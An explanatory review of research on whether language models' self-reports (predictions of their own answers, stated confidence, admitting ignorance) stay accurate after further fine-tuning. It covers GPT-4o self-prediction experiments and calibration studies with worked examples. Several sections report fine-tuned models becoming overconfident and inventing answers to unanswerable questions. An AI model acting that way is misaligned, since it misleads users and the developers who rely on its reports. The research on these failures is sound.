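# Does a language model's knowledge of itself survive further training?

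## What it means for self-knowledge to survive a weight update

A language model is a computer program that calculates which text is likely to follow the text it is given. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on large amounts of data. Many language models can also answer questions about themselves, such as how they would reply to a given prompt, what habits they picked up in training, or how likely they are to be right. Researchers call these answers self-reports. A model has self-knowledge, in a limited and practical sense, to the extent that its self-reports match what it does.

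Researchers usually check only once, on one version of a model, whether its self-reports match its behavior. Developers often keep changing the weights afterwards, and each change can alter the model's answers. The self-reports may or may not change with them. Developers want to rely on what a model reports about how it would act, or how sure it is, where testing would be slow or impossible. If those reports fit only an older version of the model, developers will trust the current version where they shouldn't.

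### Weights, checkpoints and updates

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, a program runs the model on some examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. A researcher can ask two checkpoints of the same model the same questions. The difference between their answers is the model's behavioural drift.

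Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which is called pre-training. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand polite refusals. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the fine-tuned weights as θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ, where θ₀ is the original weights and τᵢ is the change from fine-tuning. Many developers leave θ₀ untouched and train only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

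Continual learning means repeated or ongoing updates, each starting from the result of the last. The usual problem is catastrophic forgetting, where performance on old tasks falls sharply after training on new data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) attributes this to new data overwriting weights that the old tasks needed. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, identifies forgetting as the main risk of updating a model with new text. It also reports that a simple remedy, mixing old data with the new, often still works.

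A model could forget what it knows about itself in the same way as it forgets French. But an update can also make self-knowledge wrong without any forgetting, because it may change the behaviour that the knowledge describes. The correct answer to "would you refuse this request?" may be different after an update, while the correct translation of a French sentence stays the same. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that a model's self-knowledge and behaviour share the same weights, so training one tends to change the other.

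### What a model can report about itself

The easiest self-report to check is a model's prediction of its own answer, because running the prompt shows whether the prediction was right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model hypothetical questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be. They then gave the same model the prompt alone in a separate conversation and compared the results. This is self-prediction, and the share of correct predictions is the model's introspective accuracy. Binder and colleagues called it introspection only when a second, stronger model with the same training data could not make the prediction as well. They conceded that the task has no practical use in itself, since anyone who wants the answer can run the prompt.

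A model's descriptions of its own habits are harder to check. "I tend to give in when a user objects" is a claim about many conversations, so no single run can confirm it. The researcher has to estimate the actual tendency from samples, with some error. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, for each of many exam subjects, and compared those rates with the model's predictions of them.

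Stated confidence is also a form of self-knowledge, although researchers have mostly studied it separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat it as a model's description of its own expected performance. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it gets about 70% of questions right when it claims 70% confidence. Expected calibration error, a common measure, averages the gap between claimed confidence and accuracy. Measuring calibration requires an outside answer key, because the model cannot settle by itself whether its answers are true. An update can spoil calibration by changing how often the model is right or how sure it claims to be.

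Some researchers also test reports of internal states. They add a vector that represents a concept, such as "sushi", to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and then ask whether it detects an injected thought. The researchers know the right answer because they planted the concept, but what a right answer demonstrates is disputed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also reported a planted thought when the researchers left the activations alone and only wrote a prompt saying the model was obsessed with some concept. The models may have been detecting that something was odd, whatever its source. Unlike other self-reports, a report about a planted concept can't become outdated after an update, because the concept lasts for only one run. An update can only strengthen or weaken the model's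 ability to detect it.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model's self-reports match its behaviour at one checkpoint, and a developer then trains it further. To see how the update affected the reports, a researcher needs to score them against both the model's current behaviour and its behaviour before the update.

After further training, a model's reports about itself may change along with its behaviour. They then match its current behaviour about as well as before, even though nobody has taught the model anything new about itself.

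After a weight update changes a model's behaviour, its descriptions of itself may still match the old behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this worry. Developers who train a model to explain its own decisions commonly take the correct explanations from a snapshot made before the training starts. The model's behaviour drifts during training, so it may learn to explain the snapshot's decisions rather than its own.

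The reports may also become noise, and fit neither the old behaviour nor the new. This is ordinary forgetting, applied to facts about oneself.

Or the model may have had little self-knowledge to lose, because its self-reports were never specific to it. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this in nine behavioural evaluations of twelve models. When a model saw the exact test questions and predicted its own rates, its predictions correlated with its measured behaviour at +0.24. Its predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated with that behaviour at +0.28, and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated at +0.35. These results suggest that the models mostly drew on a general idea of how AI assistants behave and lacked privileged access, which is the ability to know something about oneself that another model with the same data would not know.

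The importance of that finding depends on the behaviour being tested. On a test of which exam subjects a model finds hard, Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, so a model had almost nothing distinctive to know about itself. On tests in which models act as agents under a company's policies, the share was about 97%, so a failure there is much stronger evidence against self-knowledge. A study of updates can mistake a generic self-description for self-knowledge that survived, because a description of a typical assistant still fits the updated model if it still behaves like one.

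### Self-simulation and stored self-description

Which outcome follows an update probably depends on how the model arrives at its self-reports. Two hypotheses lead to opposite predictions.

Self-simulation means answering a question about oneself by internally computing the answer one would give and reading off a property of it. Binder and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount". To give the second character of its completion, a model would compute "Fuji" in one layer and extract the "u" in a later one, without writing the word. It would compute "Fuji" with the same weights it uses to complete the sentence directly, so if an update leads it to write "Rainier" instead, its self-report should change to "a" without any training on self-reports. Binder and colleagues offer this as speculation, though one of their results fits it. Their models failed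 to predict properties of long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write, and a model can hardly compute a whole story internally before it produces the first word.

A stored self-description is a fact about itself that a model keeps in its weights and recalls as it would recall the capital of France. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices for invented people with random preferences. The model could afterwards report those preferences, and its reports correlated at 0.54 with the preferences that its choices revealed. Singh and colleagues raise the possibility that the fine-tuning stored a description of the preferences separately from the preferences themselves. If so, a later update could change the choices without changing the description. Pres and colleagues discuss the same problem with ordinary facts, where a model can memorise a new fact without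 revising the other beliefs that the fact contradicts.

How a model comes to know something about itself may depend on the kind of question it is asked. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a single answer is already present in the computation that produces it, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model to report it. By their argument, a rate, such as how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations, is not present in any single computation, so fine-tuning can only teach the model to associate a type of situation with a memorised number. If they are right, a model's predictions of its own answers should update automatically with further training, while its descriptions of its habits should become outdated. They label the argument as interpretation and leave the direct test, a search for a model's own rates in its activations, to later work.

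Either prediction could fail. Self-simulation gives an accurate report only if the new behaviour also arises when the prompt is part of a question about the model, and an update might damage the step that identifies the property being asked about. Training on behaviour might also change a stored description of the model as a side effect. A report that matches the new behaviour is therefore evidence for self-simulation, but not proof.

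Further training can also improve a model's self-knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes an experiment that trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, to choose products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden numerical preferences. At checkpoint 1000, the preferences inferred from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the preferences it stated correlated at only 0.25 with those inferred from its choices. By checkpoint 3000, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. Their tests suggest that during training the information about preferences moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words could use it. A developer who tested this model at checkpoint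 1000 would have recorded a failure that further training on the same data repaired. The setting is narrow, and a Gemma model of similar size learned to report its preferences without the delay.

The score of 0.25 shows that the model's stated preferences matched its new choices poorly. Those preferences may still have described its earlier leanings, or they may have stopped describing anything. Only a second score, comparing them with the earlier behaviour, could tell us which is true.

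### An invented example with 100 prompts

Suppose a developer asks a model to predict its own answers to 100 prompts, and 80 predictions are right. Fine-tuning then changes the model's answers to 30 of the prompts, but its predictions stay the same. If the 80 correct predictions are spread evenly across the prompts, 24 of them are for prompts whose answers changed, and these are now wrong. The other 56 are still right, so the model's accuracy at predicting its own answers drops from 80% to 56%.

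The calculation assumes that none of the six old errors on changed prompts becomes correct by chance. That is roughly fair for open-ended answers. But if the answers are yes or no, every change of answer makes an old error correct, so accuracy would fall only to 62%.

A drop of 24 points is hard to overlook. But if the update changes only 5 answers, four correct predictions become wrong and accuracy falls to 76%. On a fresh sample of 100 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, so the developer could easily attribute the drop to chance, even though the reports are wrong on every prompt where the update changed the answer.

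The overall score hides the failure because unchanged prompts far outnumber changed ones. The failure is visible when we look only at the changed prompts, as these counts for the version with 30 changed answers show. The counts again ignore lucky hits, except in the noise row, where the model guesses at random among ten possible answers.

| Reports after the update | Right on all 100 prompts | Fit the new answer on the 30 changed prompts | Fit the old answer on the 30 changed prompts |
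|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the new behaviour | 80 | 24 | 0 |
| Still describe the old behaviour | 56 | 0 | 24 |
| Noise | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Reports that were never specific to the model have no row in the table because they produce no fixed pattern. These generic reports will look out of date if the update makes the model less like a typical assistant, and will seem to have followed the change if it makes the model more typical. To detect them, the developer has to test whether a second model can predict the same answers equally well.

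A test of whether self-knowledge survived an update therefore has to separate out the prompts whose answers changed and score the model's self-reports on them against both the new and the old answers. Binder and colleagues altered a model's behaviour and counted only the prompts on which its answer had changed. Guo and colleagues scored explanations against both current and earlier behaviour, and they note that any gap between the two scores comes entirely from cases where the two behaviours differ. Where the behaviours are the same, an explanation that fits one also fits the other.

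The test needs many prompts when an update changes few answers. If 5% of answers change, the developer needs about 600 prompts to collect 30 changed ones. The answers must also be repeatable, or random variation between runs will be mistaken for an effect of the update. A developer would therefore compare answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word.

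## Confidence estimates before and after fine-tuning

Researchers have measured confidence more thoroughly than any other kind of self-knowledge, mainly because many benchmarks have answer keys, which make confidence easy to score at any checkpoint. Comparisons between checkpoints often show that a model becomes less well calibrated after an update, and much of the worry that further training spoils self-knowledge comes from this finding.

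Confidence can mean two things in these studies. Stated confidence is the model's own report, such as "90%". Researchers calculate computed confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, or from how much its answers vary across several attempts at the same question. Computed confidence shows what information a model's self-reports could draw on, but not whether they would use it.

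### How researchers score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. Researchers often use ten bins, each ten percentage points wide. The formula is:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those answers that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidence falls into three of the ten bins:

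| Average confidence in the bin | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 65% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10, so the model's confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average.

ECE doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The model in the example got 70 of the 100 questions right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had claimed 70% confidence on every question. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

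### Overconfidence after fine-tuning

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a pre-trained model, or base model, into a chat assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. They measured confidence using the probabilities the models gave to each answer option. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Adding the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the assistant's, raised ECE by another 0.027.

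All six models became less well calibrated after fine-tuning, but by very different amounts. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 0.06 to 0.11, while that of the smallest Gemma 3 model rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage did not help. With stated percentages, the ECE of the large Llama model rose from 0.17 to 0.41.

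Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", and 27 points when the models chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Putting the answer in the user's message reduced overconfidence without any retraining. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect more than an internal estimate of whether the answer is correct.

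Fine-tuning for a specific task has less uniform effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested six models on English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading-comprehension questions (the SQuAD dataset) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers computed twelve confidence scores for each model and dataset, for a total of 216 configurations. Some scores use the probabilities of the words the model writes, while others measure how much its answers vary when the researchers randomly switch off parts of the network.

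Because a translation can be partly right, the researchers could not use ECE and chose the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. A program discards the model's outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If confidence goes with quality, the average rises as the bad outputs disappear. PRR compares the area A under this curve with the areas for discarding at random and for discarding in order of true quality, which is the best possible ordering, known as the oracle:

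PRR = (A_confidence − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

Suppose three translations have quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a confidence score wrongly discards the 0.6 translation before the 0.3 one. The average quality of the remaining translations is 0.6 before any are discarded, 0.6 after the first and 0.9 after the second, which averages 0.7. An oracle that discards the worst translation first gets 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, which averages 0.75, and random discarding stays at 0.6. The score therefore gains 0.1 over random discarding and the oracle gains 0.15, so PRR is 0.1 / 0.15, or about 0.67. A PRR of 0 means the score is no better than chance, and a negative PRR means it is worse. PRR depends only on how the score orders outputs, so it would not change if a model became equally overconfident about everything.

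PRR fell after fine-tuning in 112 of the 216 configurations and rose in the other 104. Of these changes, 43 falls and 47 rises were statistically significant. The paper concludes that calibration shifts substantially, in a direction that can't be predicted from the model before fine-tuning.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of the twelve scores rise with a model's confidence and others fall, which produces mirrored results, as the paper's appendix notes. For BART, a small older model, on SQuAD, PRR rose by 0.626 for average word probability and fell by 0.638 for average entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. These are probably the same change, counted once as an improvement and once as a deterioration. Most combinations of model and dataset follow this pattern, so there would have been nearly equal numbers of improvements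 and deteriorations almost regardless of what fine-tuning did.

Before fine-tuning, the models often just continued the text instead of doing the task, so their confidence in the result meant little. The researchers therefore also compared the model after one epoch (one pass through the training data) with the final model. In this comparison, PRR fell in 110 configurations, but only two of the drops were significant.

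Measurements after each of ten epochs give the clearest sign that confidence shifts during continued training. PRR fell by up to 0.290 from one epoch to the next. Results also varied widely across random seeds, which set the random starting conditions of each training run. One confidence score compares the model's best candidate translation with a lower-ranked one. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on translation, this score's PRR dropped by an average of 0.279 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The largest drops for BART on GSM8K were only about 0.02. Picking out the worst epoch also favours chance fluctuations, which can exaggerate the drop. One more epoch of training could therefore make confidence scores much less useful, but three seeds are too few to say how often this would happen.

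The study also found that average word probability tended to rise with training even where the outputs did not improve. For Llama 3.1-8B on SQuAD, confidence rose while quality fell in 51% of test answers between the first epoch and the end of training, and the reverse happened in 12%.

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trace this kind of overconfidence to training data that the model already knows. The usual training loss for a question is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. At p = 0.8 the loss is 0.22, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. If the model already answers correctly at p = 0.8, more training can't improve its accuracy on that question, but it can still lower the loss by making the model more certain.

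To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a science dataset, by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on six equal-sized mixtures of known and unknown questions. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions increased. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. By the end, its average confidence was above 85% on both right and wrong answers. When it trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

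Deleting the known questions did not work reliably. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which teaching a model new facts made it more likely to invent things.

Their alternative, CogCalib, keeps all the data and changes the loss:

L = L_CE + I × α × L_cal

L_CE is the usual loss, and L_cal is a penalty on overconfidence. One version, label smoothing, trains the model towards a target probability slightly below 100%. α sets the strength of the penalty. I is 1 if the model's loss on an example is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. A loss below the threshold suggests that the model already knows the answer. What a model knows changes during training, so CogCalib keeps re-estimating the threshold on a separate set of questions. On Llama3-8B, CogCalib reduced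 ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to datasets outside the training domain.

### Losing and restoring the admission of ignorance

A model that answers "I don't know" is giving a simple report about its own knowledge. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. The fine-tuned model was much less likely to say it didn't know on FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, and made up answers instead.

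Shi and colleagues asked whether the model had lost the ability to recognise unanswerable questions or only the habit of admitting that it couldn't answer them. They trained it on examples of admitting ignorance, and its honesty recovered sharply after 60 training steps. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The probes worked well on the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the model before fine-tuning still worked afterwards, so the fine-tuning had barely changed how the model represents the difference.

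This is good evidence that the information survived, but not that it was about the model itself. A question with a false premise is unanswerable for everyone, so a probe could succeed by detecting something odd about the question. A stronger test would use ordinary questions that this model gets wrong and similar models get right.

The researchers' repair method is based on the idea that fine-tuning damaged only part of the network. It scores each neuron by how much the neuron matters for admitting ignorance and for the new task, then selects those that matter mostly for admitting ignorance. In the layers where fine-tuning changed these neurons most, the method resets them to their original weights, then adjusts them slightly to fit the rest of the fine-tuned network. It used 256 examples and changed about 20% of the weights.

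Shi and colleagues scored the result partly with F1, which is high when a model flags most unanswerable questions and few answerable ones. The repair raised average F1 over five tests from about 52 to 73, while accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, from 30.65% to 30.30%. By the researchers' summary measure, it recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty. However, F1 can be fairly high even when a model refuses both kinds of question almost equally often. Mixing examples of admitted ignorance into the original fine-tuning gave an F1 of 67 on FalseQA, but the model refused unanswerable questions only 2 points more often than answerable ones. With the repair, this gap in refusal rates was 18 points on FalseQA, below the unrepaired model's 23, although the average gap over the five tests rose from 31 to 43.

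Fine-tuning can also improve stated confidence if it trains confidence directly. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama3.1-70B to state a numerical confidence with each answer. They sampled the model's answer to every training question several times and noted how often it gave its most common answer. Then they measured how often answers with that level of consistency were right, and used that accuracy as the confidence the model should state. For instance, if answers that the model repeated nine times out of ten were right 60% of the time, the model would learn to state about 60% for them.

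GPT-4.1-mini trained on three datasets together and then answered new questions from those datasets and from three others that it had not trained on:

| Test set | In the training mix | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
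| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Accuracy stayed about the same, so the improvement was in how well the model judged its answers. The gains were much smaller on unfamiliar datasets, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. But AUC rose on all six datasets, so even on TruthfulQA the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

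Steyvers and colleagues also asked models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on numerical confidence did not improve these comparisons, and training on comparisons did not improve numerical confidence. Training on both improved GPT-4.1-mini at both tasks, but left Llama3.1-70B slightly worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone. This suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer one kind of question about its uncertainty without giving it general access to that uncertainty. The researchers tested the models straight after this training, so their results don't show whether the improvements would survive an unrelated update.

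### Several fine-tunings in a row

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after one period of fine-tuning. But Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned five small and medium-sized models on one task after another and retested them on the earlier tasks. They measured computed confidence with conformal prediction, which allows several possible answers when the model's confidence is low.

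The researchers take labelled questions that the model has not trained on and record the probability it gives to each correct answer. They choose a cut-off that 90% of these probabilities exceed. For each new question, they list every option whose probability is above the cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions whose list includes the correct answer, and it should be about 90%. If the cut-off is 0.15 and the model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.12 and 0.08, the list contains the first two.

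An update can sharply reduce coverage while leaving the model's top choice, and so its accuracy, unchanged. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the probabilities to 0.9, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The list now contains only the first option, so if the second option was correct, the list no longer includes the right answer.

In seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, the models lost an average of 20.6 points of coverage and 5.4 points of accuracy on earlier tasks. In the most extreme case, coverage for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy fell by 3 points. Coverage for a small Pythia model on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after training on an unrelated task, while accuracy changed by only two points. This result is less convincing because MNLI has three possible answers and the model began with an accuracy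 of 30%, so it was already guessing and had almost no accuracy to lose.

Shihab and colleagues tried ten standard remedies for forgetting on the larger Llama model, but these did not solve the problem. Mixing in 5% of the old training data reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points. Refitting the cut-off worked much better. After every update, they set a new cut-off for each earlier task using 200 labelled questions held out from training. This reduced the average coverage loss to about 1.5 points. One shared cut-off for all the tasks was less effective, because it can be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others.

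One table in the study shows refitting reducing accuracy loss from 8.3 to 1.9 points, which cannot be right for a method that leaves the weights unchanged, and another table gives the loss as 8 points. The recovery of coverage is also weak evidence that the model's probabilities are still informative. A model with uninformative probabilities could reach 90% coverage by listing almost every option, and the tables don't give the length of the lists. The experiments do show that a cut-off set for one checkpoint can fail badly at the next. They don't show whether a model's stated confidence becomes outdated in the same way, because Shihab and colleagues never asked the models how sure they were.

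### How far confidence resembles other self-knowledge

Calibration can survive an update that makes a model's self-predictions wrong, because changing an answer changes the correct self-prediction but not the facts used to judge confidence. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and assigns 70% confidence to each answer. An update then makes 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 70%, so the old confidence is still perfectly calibrated. But if the model continues to predict its old answers, its predictions for the 30 changed questions are all wrong. Conversely, if an update makes the model more confident without changing its answers, its calibration gets worse while its self-predictions remain correct.

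Steyvers and colleagues repeated their training without the step that replaced consistency with actual accuracy, so GPT-4.1-mini learned to state how consistent its answers were. Its AUC was about the same as with the full method, but its ECE on MMLU-Pro was 0.31 instead of 0.05, because the model often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. A model could therefore describe its own behaviour accurately and still be badly overconfident, so poor calibration after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model can no longer describe its own behaviour.

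Good calibration also doesn't prove that a model has privileged access to its own knowledge. Many questions are hard for most models, so a second model might estimate the first one's chances of answering correctly just as well.

Miscalibration is also easier to correct than an outdated self-prediction. Overconfidence is an error in one direction, so a developer can often reduce it by scaling down the model's probabilities or moving a cut-off, using a few hundred questions with known answers. These adjustments can't correct a model that predicts the answer it used to give, because they don't change which answer it predicts. Binder and colleagues studied the calibration of self-predictions, but these are scored against the model's own behaviour, so a developer would have to record that behaviour again after every update.

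## GPT-4o predicting its own answers after its behaviour was changed

Calibration can stay the same while a model's answers change, so it is a poor test of whether self-knowledge stays accurate after further training. In October 2024, Binder and colleagues ran the first direct test. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict its own answers, changed those answers with further fine-tuning, and checked whether its predictions matched the new answers or the old ones. The predictions matched the new answers more often, but many matched neither.

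Later researchers have extended the result and disputed its meaning. Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanations can also follow its current behaviour, as long as the training labels stay compatible with that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that scoring a model against the answers it was trained on overstates its self-knowledge, because self-prediction training also changes its behaviour. Singh and colleagues argue that a model can predict its own behaviour without representing its internal states, and that introspection in the strong sense requires such a representation.

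### A definition that needs a second model

Binder and colleagues count a model's self-report as introspection only if a stronger model with the same training data would fail to report the same fact. This rules out many true self-reports. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" doesn't count, because the model probably read it in its training data or its prompt. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" doesn't count either, because many models could work it out. But if a model reports that it would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Honduras", the report could count, because the list has no correct continuation and other models may continue it differently.

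The definition excludes some sources of knowledge but doesn't specify how a model gets knowledge that comes from elsewhere. It is also hard to apply exactly. The researchers gave the second model many examples of the first model's answers, rather than everything that had shaped the first model, and assumed that the examples were about as useful. They also acknowledge that one model's failure to report a fact doesn't prove that the fact can't be derived from the data.

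### Training a model to predict itself

The researchers' hypothetical questions were about some property of the model's answer, such as its first word, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They didn't ask for the whole answer because a model could reproduce it by ignoring the words around the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Otherwise, a model asked for the second letter of its answer could write "Honduras" first and read off the letter.

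Each model trained on about 30,000 of these questions with the correct answers. The questions came from six sets of prompts, including unfinished Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries, school science questions and dilemmas about wealth and power. The researchers tested the models on six other sets, including sequences of animals, unfinished stories and the MMLU exam questions, so the models could not succeed by memorising the training questions.

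GPT-4o's accuracy on the new sets rose from 32.6% before training to 49.4% afterwards. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5 from 16.3% to 37.3%. Some of this gain probably has nothing to do with self-knowledge, because the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as a wrong prediction.

The gain also depended on which property of its answer GPT-4o was predicting. Its accuracy rose from 19.0% to 49.8% for the second character, but only from 7.4% to 8.8% for the third word.

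### The cross-prediction control

A model could learn to predict itself as an outsider would, from 30,000 examples of its answers. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's answers, then compared the two models' predictions on the new sets.

Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted them with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted them with 36.6%. A difference in general ability could explain one of these gaps, but not both. GPT-3.5 was the exception. Its advantage over other models in predicting itself was only 0.8 points, so it had almost no privileged access that further training could remove.

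The comparison slightly favours the second model. Self-prediction training changes a model's answers a little, so the researchers trained the second model on the answers the first model gave after that training, whereas the first model had learned from its earlier answers.

The researchers also tested whether too little data or misleading wording had put the second model at a disadvantage. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The original questions asked the second model what "you" would answer, even though the answers came from another model. Changing "you" to "another model" raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself at 48.6%.

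### Changing GPT-4o's answers

To change GPT-4o's behaviour, Binder and colleagues took the version that had already learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training examples were ordinary prompts and answers, with no questions about what the model would do. Training on random text could also have changed its behaviour, but the researchers wanted its new answers to remain sensible and about as complex as the old ones. They did not need GPT-4o to copy Claude exactly.

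The fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts that weren't among the 1,000 examples. The researchers took held-out prompts on which the answer had changed and asked the altered model to predict properties of its answers. They scored each prediction against the model's answers from both before and after the fine-tuning.

The altered model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The table gives the results for five properties and the overall average. The last column gives the share of predictions that matched neither.

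| Property of the answer | Matched new behaviour | Matched old behaviour | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6% | 22.5% | 33.9% |
| Second character | 33.8% | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Third character | 24.9% | 18.3% | 56.8% |
| Ethical stance | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Among given options | 66.4% | 33.6% | 0% |
| Average of properties | 35.4% | 21.7% | 42.9% |

"Ethical stance" means whether the model would choose, for example, the wealth-seeking option, and "among given options" means whether its answer would be one of those listed. Both are yes-or-no questions, so every prediction matches either the new answer or the old one, and random guessing would score 50%. The model did clearly better on both. The average is lower than 48.9%, the mean of the five properties shown, so it must include other, harder properties or give the harder ones more weight.

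GPT-4o had not been trained on any questions about its new behaviour paired with the correct answers. If it had only memorised facts about its old answers, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new. Instead, they matched the new behaviour more often for all five properties. Binder and colleagues found similar results for GPT-4 and weaker ones for GPT-3.5, which had shown little special knowledge of itself in the first place.

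However, about 43% of the predictions matched neither the new nor the old answer. Some of the 21.7% that matched the old behaviour may have come from errors in working out the new answer rather than from outdated memories, because the old answer was often a plausible reply to the prompt.

### How much self-knowledge the update cost

GPT-4o scored 49.4% after self-prediction training, measured on all the prompts in the held-out sets, and 35.4% after the behavioural change, measured only on prompts whose answers changed. Because the prompts differ, the 14-point gap does not measure the update's effect on self-knowledge.

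The answers that changed were probably harder to predict even without an update. If GPT-4o gives "Togo" a probability of 52% and "Honduras" 48%, a small change to its weights can reverse the order and so change its answer at temperature 0. If it gives "Togo" 95%, the same change would leave its answer the same. The prompts whose answers changed will therefore include many near-ties, where a slight error in the model's prediction of itself is enough to make the prediction wrong.

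A fair measure of the lost accuracy would compare how well GPT-4o predicted its old answers before the update with how well it predicted its new answers afterwards, using the same prompts. The researchers' main comparison doesn't include the score from before the update. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's predictions moved towards its new behaviour, but not how much accuracy they lost.

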